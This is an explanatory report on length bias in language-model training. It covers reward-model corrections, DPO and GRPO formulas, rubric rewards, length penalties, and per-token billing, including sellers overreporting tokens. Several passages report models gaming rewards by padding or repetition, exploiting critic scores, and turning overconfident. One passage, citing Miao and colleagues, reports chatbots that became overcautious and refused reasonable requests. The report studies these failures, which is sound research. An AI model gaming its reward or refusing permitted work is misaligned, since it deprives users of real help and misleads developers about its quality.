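The trained chatbots are better evidence for the method. With DPO labels from the corrected reward model, answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B averaged 174 tokens instead of 254. Qwen's length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6 to 62.2 percent, and its ordinary win rate from 61.7 to 67.3 percent. The increase in the ordinary rate is more convincing, because an AI judge with no length correction would tend to favour the longer answers.

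### Why DPO can lengthen answers

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy, rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

Putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss removes the need for a separate reward model. The constant cancels because both answers have the same prompt, which leaves

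$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If preferred answers tend to be longer, the policy can learn to write longer answers, just as a reward model can learn to score them higher.

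The loss also depends on the length of the answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has made every token 5 percent more likely than under the starting model. The implied reward is then about 0.49 for a 100-token answer and 1.46 for a 300-token one, even though the gain per token is the same.

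In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a correction that charges for length. They subtract $\alpha$ points per token from the reward in the original training objective and then repeat the derivation. The result is the DPO loss with one more term:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

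The plus sign lets length account for part of the preference, which leaves less for the policy to learn, although it may look like a mistake that helps longer answers. If $\alpha = 0.01$ and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the formula already gives the preferred answer a 73 percent chance of winning at the start of training, when both logarithms are zero. The pair then changes the policy only about half as much as it would under ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, its chance is 27 percent, and the pair changes the policy about one and a half times as much as under ordinary DPO.

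SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced the same year, removes the effect of adding up more tokens. It drops the starting model and uses the average log-probability per token as the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

The number $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other's. SimPO's reward is an average over tokens, so it doesn't grow just because an answer is longer. But SimPO doesn't change the labels, so if raters chose padded answers, it still makes the policy more likely to write them. Lu and colleagues (2024) kept the starting model and compared an equal number of tokens from each answer, which addresses the same effect of length on the reward.

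Two later papers, each promoting a method of its own, tested Park and colleagues' term and found modest effects. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) used it in repeated rounds of DPO, in which the model's latest answers supply the next set of pairs, and found only a limited reduction in length. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, the term shortened one model's answers from 437 tokens to 407 and another's from 701 to 691. Adding the classifier penalty to the DPO loss shortened them slightly more, to 405 and 685, and produced higher win rates.

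Changing the labels seems to work better than changing the loss. Calibrated scores shortened answers by 22 percent in Huang and colleagues' experiment, and bias fitting shortened them by 31 percent in Zhao and colleagues', although the models and data differed. One likely reason is that Park and colleagues' term only changes how much each pair counts. Training still makes the preferred answer in every pair more likely, even if it was preferred because of padding, whereas a corrected reward model can reverse the label.

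### How much bias remains

Some corrections bring the correlation between reward and length close to zero, and others barely reduce it. The classifier method lowered it only from 0.533 to 0.468 on RM-Bench, another test for reward models, though that was the lowest correlation of any method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. The policy trained with that reward model still wrote answers 10 percent shorter than the baseline's, averaging 679 tokens instead of 754.

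The ordinary reward model in that study learned to favour length even though the preferred answers in its training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt). A preference for longer answers among raters can't easily explain this. The underlying language model may already have associated length with quality, or the reward model may have learned to favour length from a subset of the pairs. Some of the longer test answers may also have been better, in which case part of the remaining correlation isn't a bias.

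A near-zero correlation between length and reward can also be misleading. *One Bias After Another* applied local regression to the scores that five reward models gave to answers from AlpacaEval prompts. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and four of the five models now tended to score shorter answers higher.

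The two figures can differ because some prompts call for longer answers than others. Suppose a reward model gives high scores to answers about history, which are long, and low scores to answers about spelling, which are short, but length has no effect on how it ranks two answers to the same question. Its scores still correlate with length overall, so calibration deducts points from the longer of two history answers, even though that answer never got a bonus for its length. Policy training depends on how the scores of possible answers to the same prompt compare, so the second figure matters more.

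Shinoda and colleagues found that calibration can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. RM-Bench has an easy set, in which the better answer is longer or more elaborately formatted, and a hard set, in which the better answer is plainer. Local regression raised one reward model's accuracy on the hard set from 49.8 to 80.1 percent but lowered it on the easy set from 88.4 to 59.6 percent. The model's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3 percent.

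Their own method finds neurons in the reward model whose activity rises or falls with length and four other style features, such as exclamation marks. It then fixes those neurons, fewer than 2 percent of the total, at their median values. This mostly avoided the trade-off, but partly because it changed so little. The same reward model scored 89.0 percent on the easy set and 49.0 percent on the hard one, almost the same as before.

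### The case against removing length altogether

A request to explain something to a five-year-old may need more words than a question about what makes garlic spicy. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, use examples like these to argue that a correction should depend on the prompt. Their reward model has a quality score and a length score, as ODIN does, but keeps both:

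$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + p(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

The weight $p(x)$ comes from a third head, which takes only the prompt as input and learns how much length should count. If $p(x)$ is zero, the formula reduces to ODIN's quality score.

They compared this adaptive model with three others on the WebGPT data. The table shows each reward model's errors, in percent, and the average answer length of a policy trained with it.

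| Reward model | Errors, all pairs | Errors, longer answer preferred | Errors, shorter answer preferred | Policy's answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.8 | 19.5 | 64.2 | 261 |
| Balanced data | 40.9 | 44.3 | 37.2 | 125 |
| ODIN | 42.1 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 206 |
| Adaptive | 36.8 | 30.5 | 46.6 | 228 |

Balancing and ODIN more than doubled the errors on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and made the reward model less accurate overall. ODIN was right 57.9 percent of the time, hardly better than always choosing the longer answer, which would be right in about 56 percent of WebGPT pairs, judging by Singhal and colleagues' figures. The adaptive model was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one and relied on length much less.

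GPT-4o judged the policies trained with each corrected reward against the one trained with the ordinary reward. The adaptive policy won 37 percent of comparisons and lost 28 percent. ODIN's policy won 28 percent and lost 31 percent, and the balanced policy won 25 percent and lost 45 percent. The balanced policy's answers were less than half as long as the ordinary policy's, so some may have left out things people needed.

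Bu and colleagues call a prompt "length-sensitive" when the longer answer won, but that answer may have won because it was correct. The table therefore shows that weakening the preference for length lowers accuracy when the longer answer is the better one, but not that those users wanted more text. In a more direct test, Bu and colleagues took questions from online forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice, and measured how closely people's ratings followed length in each. The adaptive model relied on length more in the forums where people did, whereas ODIN relied on it little in all of them.

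The gain in accuracy did not appear in every setting. With Llama-3-8B as the base model, the adaptive reward model was right 63.3 percent of the time and the ordinary one 64.5 percent. The ordinary model was also more accurate on the Stack data, at 60.7 percent to 59.1 percent. The adaptive model beat balancing and ODIN in every test, so its advantage over other corrections is clearer than over no correction.

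Zhao and colleagues' method tries to remove the effect of length on reward completely, but they acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. They leave open whether the correlation between length and reward should be zero.

Even so, a developer might have reason to give length less weight than raters do. Training exaggerates whatever is rewarded, so a reward that exactly matched raters' taste for length could still produce answers longer than they want. Zhao and colleagues' results with Qwen2.5-7B fit this argument. Their corrected reward model agreed with people slightly less often than the ordinary one (69.8 percent against 70.1), but training with it produced a better chatbot.

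### Reward models that penalise long correct answers

Some developers now select preference data to stop their reward models from favouring length. *One Bias After Another* found that this can overcorrect. The researchers had a small language model answer each of a set of grade-school maths questions many times, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then told the model to rewrite each correct answer at two or three times its length, and the rewrites averaged 477 words.

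A reward model should prefer the correct answer whether it is concise or verbose. The next table shows how often five reward models did so, in percent. DeBERTa is from 2023, and the other four are newer and were among the best available when the researchers chose them.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Verbose correct answer, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
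| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was much longer. The recent models had the opposite problem: they preferred the wrong answer on 15 to 25 percent of questions when the correct one was concise, and on 29 to 44 percent when it was verbose. They still favoured correct answers on the whole, and if some rewrites introduced mistakes, part of the drop in their preference for correct answers is justified. But for a user who needs help with a sum, a correct answer is more useful than a wrong one even if it is verbose.

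The correction in the last column works inside the reward model. The researchers average the model's internal representation of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that roughly stands for verbosity. Before the reward model computes its score, they remove that direction from its representation $h$ of each answer:

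$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The same procedure works for a bias in either direction because it removes the model's information about verbosity instead of adding a penalty or a bonus. It brought three of the four recent models close to their accuracy on concise answers. The small improvement for the fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, could be chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. With DeBERTa, the procedure removed the preference for length but left the model no more accurate than guessing.

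All four recent models still tended to give higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Adding a length penalty on the basis of these correlations alone would make the maths errors worse. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correction that raised accuracy on verbose answers from 56.2 to 75.5 percent also raised the correlation with length, from 0.37 to 0.44.

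## Length in reinforcement learning objectives and penalties

Developers can also train a model without raters or a reward model. If a maths question has a known answer, a short program can compare it with the model's final answer and give a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This reward does not depend on length, yet answers often grow longer in this kind of training too. The best-known case is the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to check its own work.

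*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes some of the growth in answer length to a training formula that penalised long wrong answers too lightly.

### Dividing by length in GRPO

DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an "advantage" that compares its reward with the rest of the group:

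$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of an answer with a positive advantage more likely and those of an answer with a negative advantage less likely. Apart from a limit on how far one update can move the policy, the quantity that GRPO maximises is

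$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\rho_{i,t}\,A_i$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $|o_i|$ is the length of answer $i$ in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of token $t$ divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer.

The flaw is the division by $|o_i|$, the answer's length in tokens. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token receives a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages each token of the short answer, including its end marker, ten times as strongly. Similarly, if a writer paid by the word were fined a fixed amount for every bad article, the fine per word would fall as the article got longer.

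The effect is reversed for correct answers, because each token of a short answer gets a larger share of the reward of 1. The formula therefore favours brevity in correct answers and length in wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, the older algorithm, although the PPO formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers copied it from code for the first stage of training, where it is harmless because the software packs text into blocks of a fixed size. If they are right, many developers accidentally gave long wrong answers an advantage.

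Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes the division by length or divides by a constant instead. The next table uses a constant of 1,000.

| Answer | Advantage | Per token under GRPO | Per token under Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.010 | +0.001 |
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

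Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation. That division gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on school competition problems. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on five maths benchmarks much shorter, without reducing accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, which was then a record for a model of its size.

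Other researchers have found signs of the same bias. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote longer answers than a model trained only on correct ones, as the formula predicts. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. This is weaker evidence, because harder questions might lead to both longer answers and more mistakes. Liu and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem by using the same questions for both methods.

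The correction seems to do little harm to performance. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments with the unbiased version and found the same performance trends. Several other algorithms listed in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also leave out the division by length.

### Longer answers to harder questions

The flaw doesn't explain all of the growth. Answers also got longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so some of the extra reasoning probably helped the model solve problems.

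It is harder to tell which parts helped. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. Such remarks became more common after training, but answers containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the length of reasoning matters mainly on questions that a model gets right only some of the time. This makes sense, since extra reasoning adds little to a question the model always solves and may not be enough to solve one far beyond its ability. The paper proposes estimating during training whether longer or shorter reasoning currently helps with each question, and rewarding length accordingly.

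It also tested simpler rewards. Rewarding short answers sometimes made them longer. Rewarding long answers made them longer, but later in training the model lengthened them by repeating itself in cycles. This is padding in the strict sense, because the repetition added rewarded tokens without helping to solve the problem.

### Checklists that mostly reward additions

Because a program can't check a medical explanation the way it can check a sum, developers may score such answers against a checklist, or rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues did this in the experiments described earlier, and they also looked at what the rubrics rewarded.

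Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Items that reward the presence of something in an answer, such as a fact, a safety warning or a certain format, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Items that require the grader to verify a claim or that forbid something carried only 8.6 percent.

Suppose a rubric has nine items for content and one for avoiding false claims, each worth a point. A short answer that covers five content items and makes no false claims scores 6. A much longer one that covers eight and makes a false claim scores 8. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but they can't list every way it might mislead or ramble.

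In the medical experiment with the stronger grader, answers satisfied 42.5 percent of content items after training, up from 27.6 percent, and 49.6 percent of items of the other kind, down slightly from 51.6 percent. Three leading AI models compared answers from before and after training. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4 percent without it. The next table shows how their 1-to-7 ratings without the rubric changed.

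| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

Answers became much longer during training and made more claims, including more false ones. Only the rubric's content items were linked to longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with a different balance of items, which would have tested whether the rubric caused the growth, and they ran each experiment only once.

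When GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, graded the medical answers, the share of newly credited items that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Typical grading mistakes included giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a requirement or only touched on the right topic. An answer that mentions many things briefly can benefit from both mistakes.

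Researchers have proposed several changes to how rubric points add up:

- *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical item and recover the points from easy ones. One alternative is to give credit for a group of items only if the answer satisfies all of them.
- *LongTraceRL* (2026), on questions about long documents, gives rubric points only to answers that are correct overall. When wrong answers could earn them too, the model drifted towards listing likely-looking names from the text, and its average benchmark score was 57.1 instead of 59.0.
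- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the rubric as written but randomly varies which items count. This makes it harder to profit from any one item, but if nine tenths of the weight rewards additions, a random selection of items will usually do so too.

A developer can also penalize length directly. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers to questions about sound recordings grew without limit under a rubric reward with no length penalty. Adding a penalty kept their length stable. Under ordinary GRPO with no rubric, answers shrank almost to nothing because the model learned to answer without showing any reasoning. GRPO's division by length, which favours short correct answers, may have contributed, though the paper doesn't test this.

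### Charging for tokens

Reasoning models can use thousands of tokens on a problem that needs far fewer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the same answer gets the same reward whether the model took 50 tokens or 2,000 to reach it. Many developers therefore add one of several kinds of length penalty.

The simplest reward with a length penalty deducts a small amount for every token in a correct answer and gives every wrong answer zero. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that combining rewards for correctness and brevity in this way often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the question. A correct solution to a hard problem usually needs more steps, so it loses more of its reward.

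Another kind of penalty starts only near the maximum length, much as the Star Chamber charged for copying only beyond sixteen sheets. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) adjusts this penalty for a question's difficulty, measured by the share of attempts that succeed. In the simplest version, a correct answer gets 90 percent of the full penalty if the model solves the question nine times in ten, and 10 percent if it solves it once in ten. Answers cut off at the maximum length always get the full penalty, so the model can't gain by writing until it is cut off on hard questions.

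Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested 11 reward designs on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model to find out why such training sometimes collapses, with both length and accuracy dropping sharply. In their main series, the reward, apart from a bonus for correct formatting, was

$$r = c + 0.3\,c\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right) - w\,(1-c)\left(1-\frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

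where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length of the reasoning and $L$ is the maximum length. The second term is a bonus for short correct answers. The weight $w$ determines how much the length of wrong answers matters. The table shows accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets. Before training, the model scored 88.8 percent with 5,553 tokens.

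| Training step | $w=0$, first run | $w=0$, second run | $w=0.01$ | $w=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6% (4,678) | 87.8% (2,778) | 87.8% (2,879) | 86.8% (3,874) |
| 800 | 87.0% (2,977) | 67.8% (970) | 65.4% (1,005) | 82.8% (1,812) |
| 1,000 | 87.8% (2,571) | 55.8% (984) | 62.4% (881) | 67.8% (1,392) |
| 1,200 | 84.4% (2,255) | 59.6% (591) | 65.8% (901) | 66.2% (1,453) |

In the first run, the penalty cut token use by 54 percent after 1,000 steps, and accuracy fell by one point. The run with $w=0.01$ looked just as good at step 400, with 48 percent fewer tokens and the same one-point loss. Over the next 400 steps it lost 22 more points, a drop that a developer could not have foreseen from the early results alone.

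Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation. If a group has two wrong answers, of 1,000 and 1,001 tokens, and the reward deducts a tiny amount per token, their rewards are almost identical. But dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns the gap into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for one correct and one wrong answer, so a difference of one token matters as much as being right. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help because the division cancels out the change. The same thing can happen when every answer is correct and only the bonus for brevity separates them. Yes-or-no penalties avoid the problem whenever all the answers fall on the same side of the length limit, since their rewards are then identical.

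The explanation is convincing for the division, but the experiment is weaker evidence that penalising wrong answers causes the collapse. One of the two runs with $w=0$ also collapsed, so the bonus for short correct answers can cause a collapse on its own. The formula for these runs, as printed, also deducts most from *short* wrong answers, which should make wrong answers longer, the opposite of what the explanation requires. Either the formula has a sign error or something else made these runs collapse.

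Lee and colleagues' method gives a bonus for brevity only to correct answers, measures their length against a running average, and weakens that incentive when accuracy falls. It cut tokens by 62 percent on the same problems, with accuracy comparable to the original model's.

A reward can also favour short answers without a length penalty. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether an answer would turn out correct, then used its score as the reward. Among answers to the same problem that were equally right or wrong, longer ones scored lower. A policy trained on the raw score stopped reasoning altogether. Subtracting the effect of length was not enough, because the policy exploited any remaining dependence on length, in either direction. Turning the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward stopped this, because raising the score of an answer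 that already passed no longer increased its reward. Training then worked about as well as it did with the true answers.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

In these maths experiments, a program could count how many answers were still correct. Preference training has no such check, and Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty there can do damage that is easy to miss. In one form, which they call "reward bias substitution", removing one bias from a reward leads the policy to exploit another, much as Kenyan writers paid by the click moved from local news to politics.

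They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta chatbot with 3 billion parameters, using GRPO and a widely used reward model. The reward was

$$\tilde{R} = R_{\mathrm{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $R_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting four times.

They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions and on trivia questions without answer options. For each trivia question, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be correct. The calibration error in the table measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The last row shows how often the model stated higher confidence for a randomly picked correct answer than for a randomly picked wrong one.

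| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Higher confidence when correct | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

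The penalty shortened answers by a sixth, as intended. With the larger penalty, though, trivia accuracy fell by 15 points while the model's stated confidence rose by four. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty caused the damage. Checking only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the drop in trivia accuracy and the rise in confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not certain, but" add tokens, and earlier research found that reward models tend to score hedged answers lower even when they are correct. Dropping these phrases would reduce the penalty and might raise the score. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test whether the reward model rewarded confidence in these runs.

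It also doesn't explain the largest change, since most of the increase in calibration error came from the model being wrong more often, not more confident. Hedging less shouldn't make a model forget facts, and the multiple-choice results suggest that it hadn't lost its knowledge in general. More refusals could also have lowered its score. The researchers think this unlikely, but they didn't measure it.

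The alternative explanation to substitution is that the penalty was too strong and damaged the answers directly. Lamparth and colleagues call this overcorrection and reject it here because confidence also changed. The distinction between the two explanations rests on a shift of only four points.

The size of the damage is uncertain too. The 95 percent interval for trivia accuracy at $\lambda=8$ runs from 29 to 52 percent, and most of the changes at $\lambda=4$ could be due to chance. The experiment used one small chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single AI judge graded the trivia answers. Training cut answers off at 256 tokens, far fewer than chatbots often write. The results show that a length penalty can have this side effect, but not how often it does in larger models or with a milder penalty.

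A length penalty may also affect other habits that are connected to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could encourage flattery. In their training experiment, however, the model gave in to a user's objections about as often with the penalty as without it.

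### What a fixed set of answers can't reveal

Researchers often test a reward model corrected for length bias on a fixed set of answers, checking that its scores no longer follow length and that it still scores better answers higher. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one.

The proof uses a simplified setting where answers differ in only three features, which can represent length, confidence and true quality. The reward model gives equal credit for all three, and the correction removes the credit for length. In the fixed test set, the three features are unrelated. In every test on that set, length no longer counts and nothing else has changed.

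The correction's effect in training depends on the starting model. Before the correction, the reward favoured long answers, so it also favoured any feature that tended to accompany length in that model's writing. Removing the credit for length removes this indirect boost. The table shows four starting models, with $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, set to 1 and changes measured in standard deviations. In this simplified setting, each feature changes by the negative of its correlation with length.

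| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four rows, so the test results must be the same too. The missing information is how the starting model writes, and neither a larger test set nor knowing the true quality of every answer in it would provide that.

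The proof shows that such cases can exist, but not how common they are. Fixed tests still give developers some information. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found a correlation of 0.61 between a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark and how well PPO training turned out. The proof also has an exception for test sets made up of the starting model's own answers. Researchers can then, in principle, estimate the outcome by giving more weight to the answers that training would make more likely. This estimate becomes unreliable when the trained model writes answers that the original almost never would.

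According to a second theorem, researchers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring both true quality and the other features in answers from policies trained with and without the correction. This is nearly true by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, true quality is hard to measure, which is why developers used a proxy.

Lamparth and colleagues also tried two published corrections on five reward models, using each to choose the best of 64 answers. One was Huang and colleagues' calibration method, which had almost eliminated the overall correlation between score and length. Compared with the uncorrected model's choices, its choices lost slightly more often than they won for two reward models, won slightly more often for two, and tied for the fifth. With this method, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent for one reward model. The other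 correction, which removes a direction for verbosity inside the reward model, improved on the uncorrected model in four of the five cases, though most of the differences were under two percentage points. Three of the researchers had helped to develop that method.

### Thirty corrections and the checks they lacked

The researchers then reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training, including several from the previous section. None was published with enough information to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

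With five of the 30 methods, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these came from the researchers' own tests. Another 12 improved the trained model's answers, but their developers didn't measure enough other features to rule out a side effect. For the remaining 13, the developers didn't measure how the correction changed the quality of a trained model's answers. None of the developers of the 30 methods checked whether the trained model had become more confident.

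This is a finding about missing evidence, and many of the corrections may work well. Most of their developers also had no reason to look for a problem that nobody had yet named. For anyone proposing a new correction, Lamparth and colleagues recommend four checks:

- Use the corrected reward to train a policy, or at least to choose the best of several answers, and examine the answers that result.
- Measure confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as length and quality.
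- Report how widely the reward scores are spread before and after the correction. A change in scale alters the effect of the KL penalty even if the ranking of answers stays the same.
- Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

They also suggest applying only part of the correction if quality falls. If a weaker version improves the answers, the original was too strong. If no weaker version helps, the correction has probably removed something useful that longer answers tend to have.

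These checks can rule out only the side effects that someone thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three chatbots with a length penalty like the one Singhal and colleagues used. Late in training the answers still got worse, but this time the models had become too cautious and refused reasonable requests. A developer who measured only length, confidence and sycophancy could have missed this change.

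## What AI companies are paid for

A company's effort to shorten its model's answers may depend on whether long answers make it money. AI companies earn money in three main ways. Software developers who build on a model usually pay per token, many chatbot users pay a flat subscription, and free users may see ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists all three among the company's sources of income.

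A company that charges per token profits from generating more tokens, as long as each one sells for more than it costs to generate. Under a flat subscription, extra tokens add costs but no revenue, so the company gains from generating fewer, provided that customers don't cancel. A company that sells advertising gains from whatever gives it more chances to show ads, which usually means more time and attention from users.

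OpenAI charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Terra, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The table applies those prices to 1,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each. It also uses two purely illustrative assumptions: running the model costs the seller 40 percent of the list price, and a subscriber pays $20 a month and asks 1,000 questions.

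| | 500-token answers (dollars) | 1,000-token answers (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| Revenue, price per token | 3.50 | 6.00 |
| Profit, price per token | 2.10 | 3.60 |
| Revenue, subscription | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Profit, subscription | 18.60 | 17.60 |

Doubling the length of answers raises profit by 71 percent when the seller charges per token and lowers it by 5 percent when it charges a subscription. The drop is larger for heavy users. On a subscriber who asks 10,000 questions a month, the seller makes 6 dollars if the answers are short and loses 4 dollars if they are long.

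The table assumes that customers don't react. A seller charging per token would be worse off with the longer answers only if they drove away more than about 42 percent of its business. That is a large share, but a buyer who can get the same work done elsewhere for $3.50 has a good reason to leave.

### Reporting more tokens than the model wrote

A seller who charges per token can also raise the bill without changing the answer. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word.

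They treat the customer as the principal and the seller as the agent, as Holmstrom and Milgrom did with an employer and a worker. One difference is that the agent sets the terms of pay here. In simplified form, the seller's profit on an answer is

$$U = r\,\tilde{n} - c\,n - v$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens the model generated, $\tilde{n}$ is the number the seller reports, $r$ is the price per token, and $c$ is the cost of generating one. The last term, $v$, is whatever the seller spends on making a false report look believable. An honest seller reports $\tilde{n} = n$ and spends nothing on $v$. Raising $\tilde{n}$ brings in more money and leaves the cost of generation the same.

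Competition can make this worse. Suppose one seller charges 5 dollars per million tokens and a rival advertises the same model for 4 dollars but reports 25 percent more tokens. The bills are identical, but the rival looks cheaper and may win more customers.

A customer could catch crude misreporting if the seller had to publish the probability the model gave to each token. Many services let a model choose only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a limit, $p$, so a reported token outside that set can't be genuine. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest report that would pass this check is NP-hard, meaning no known efficient method works in every case.

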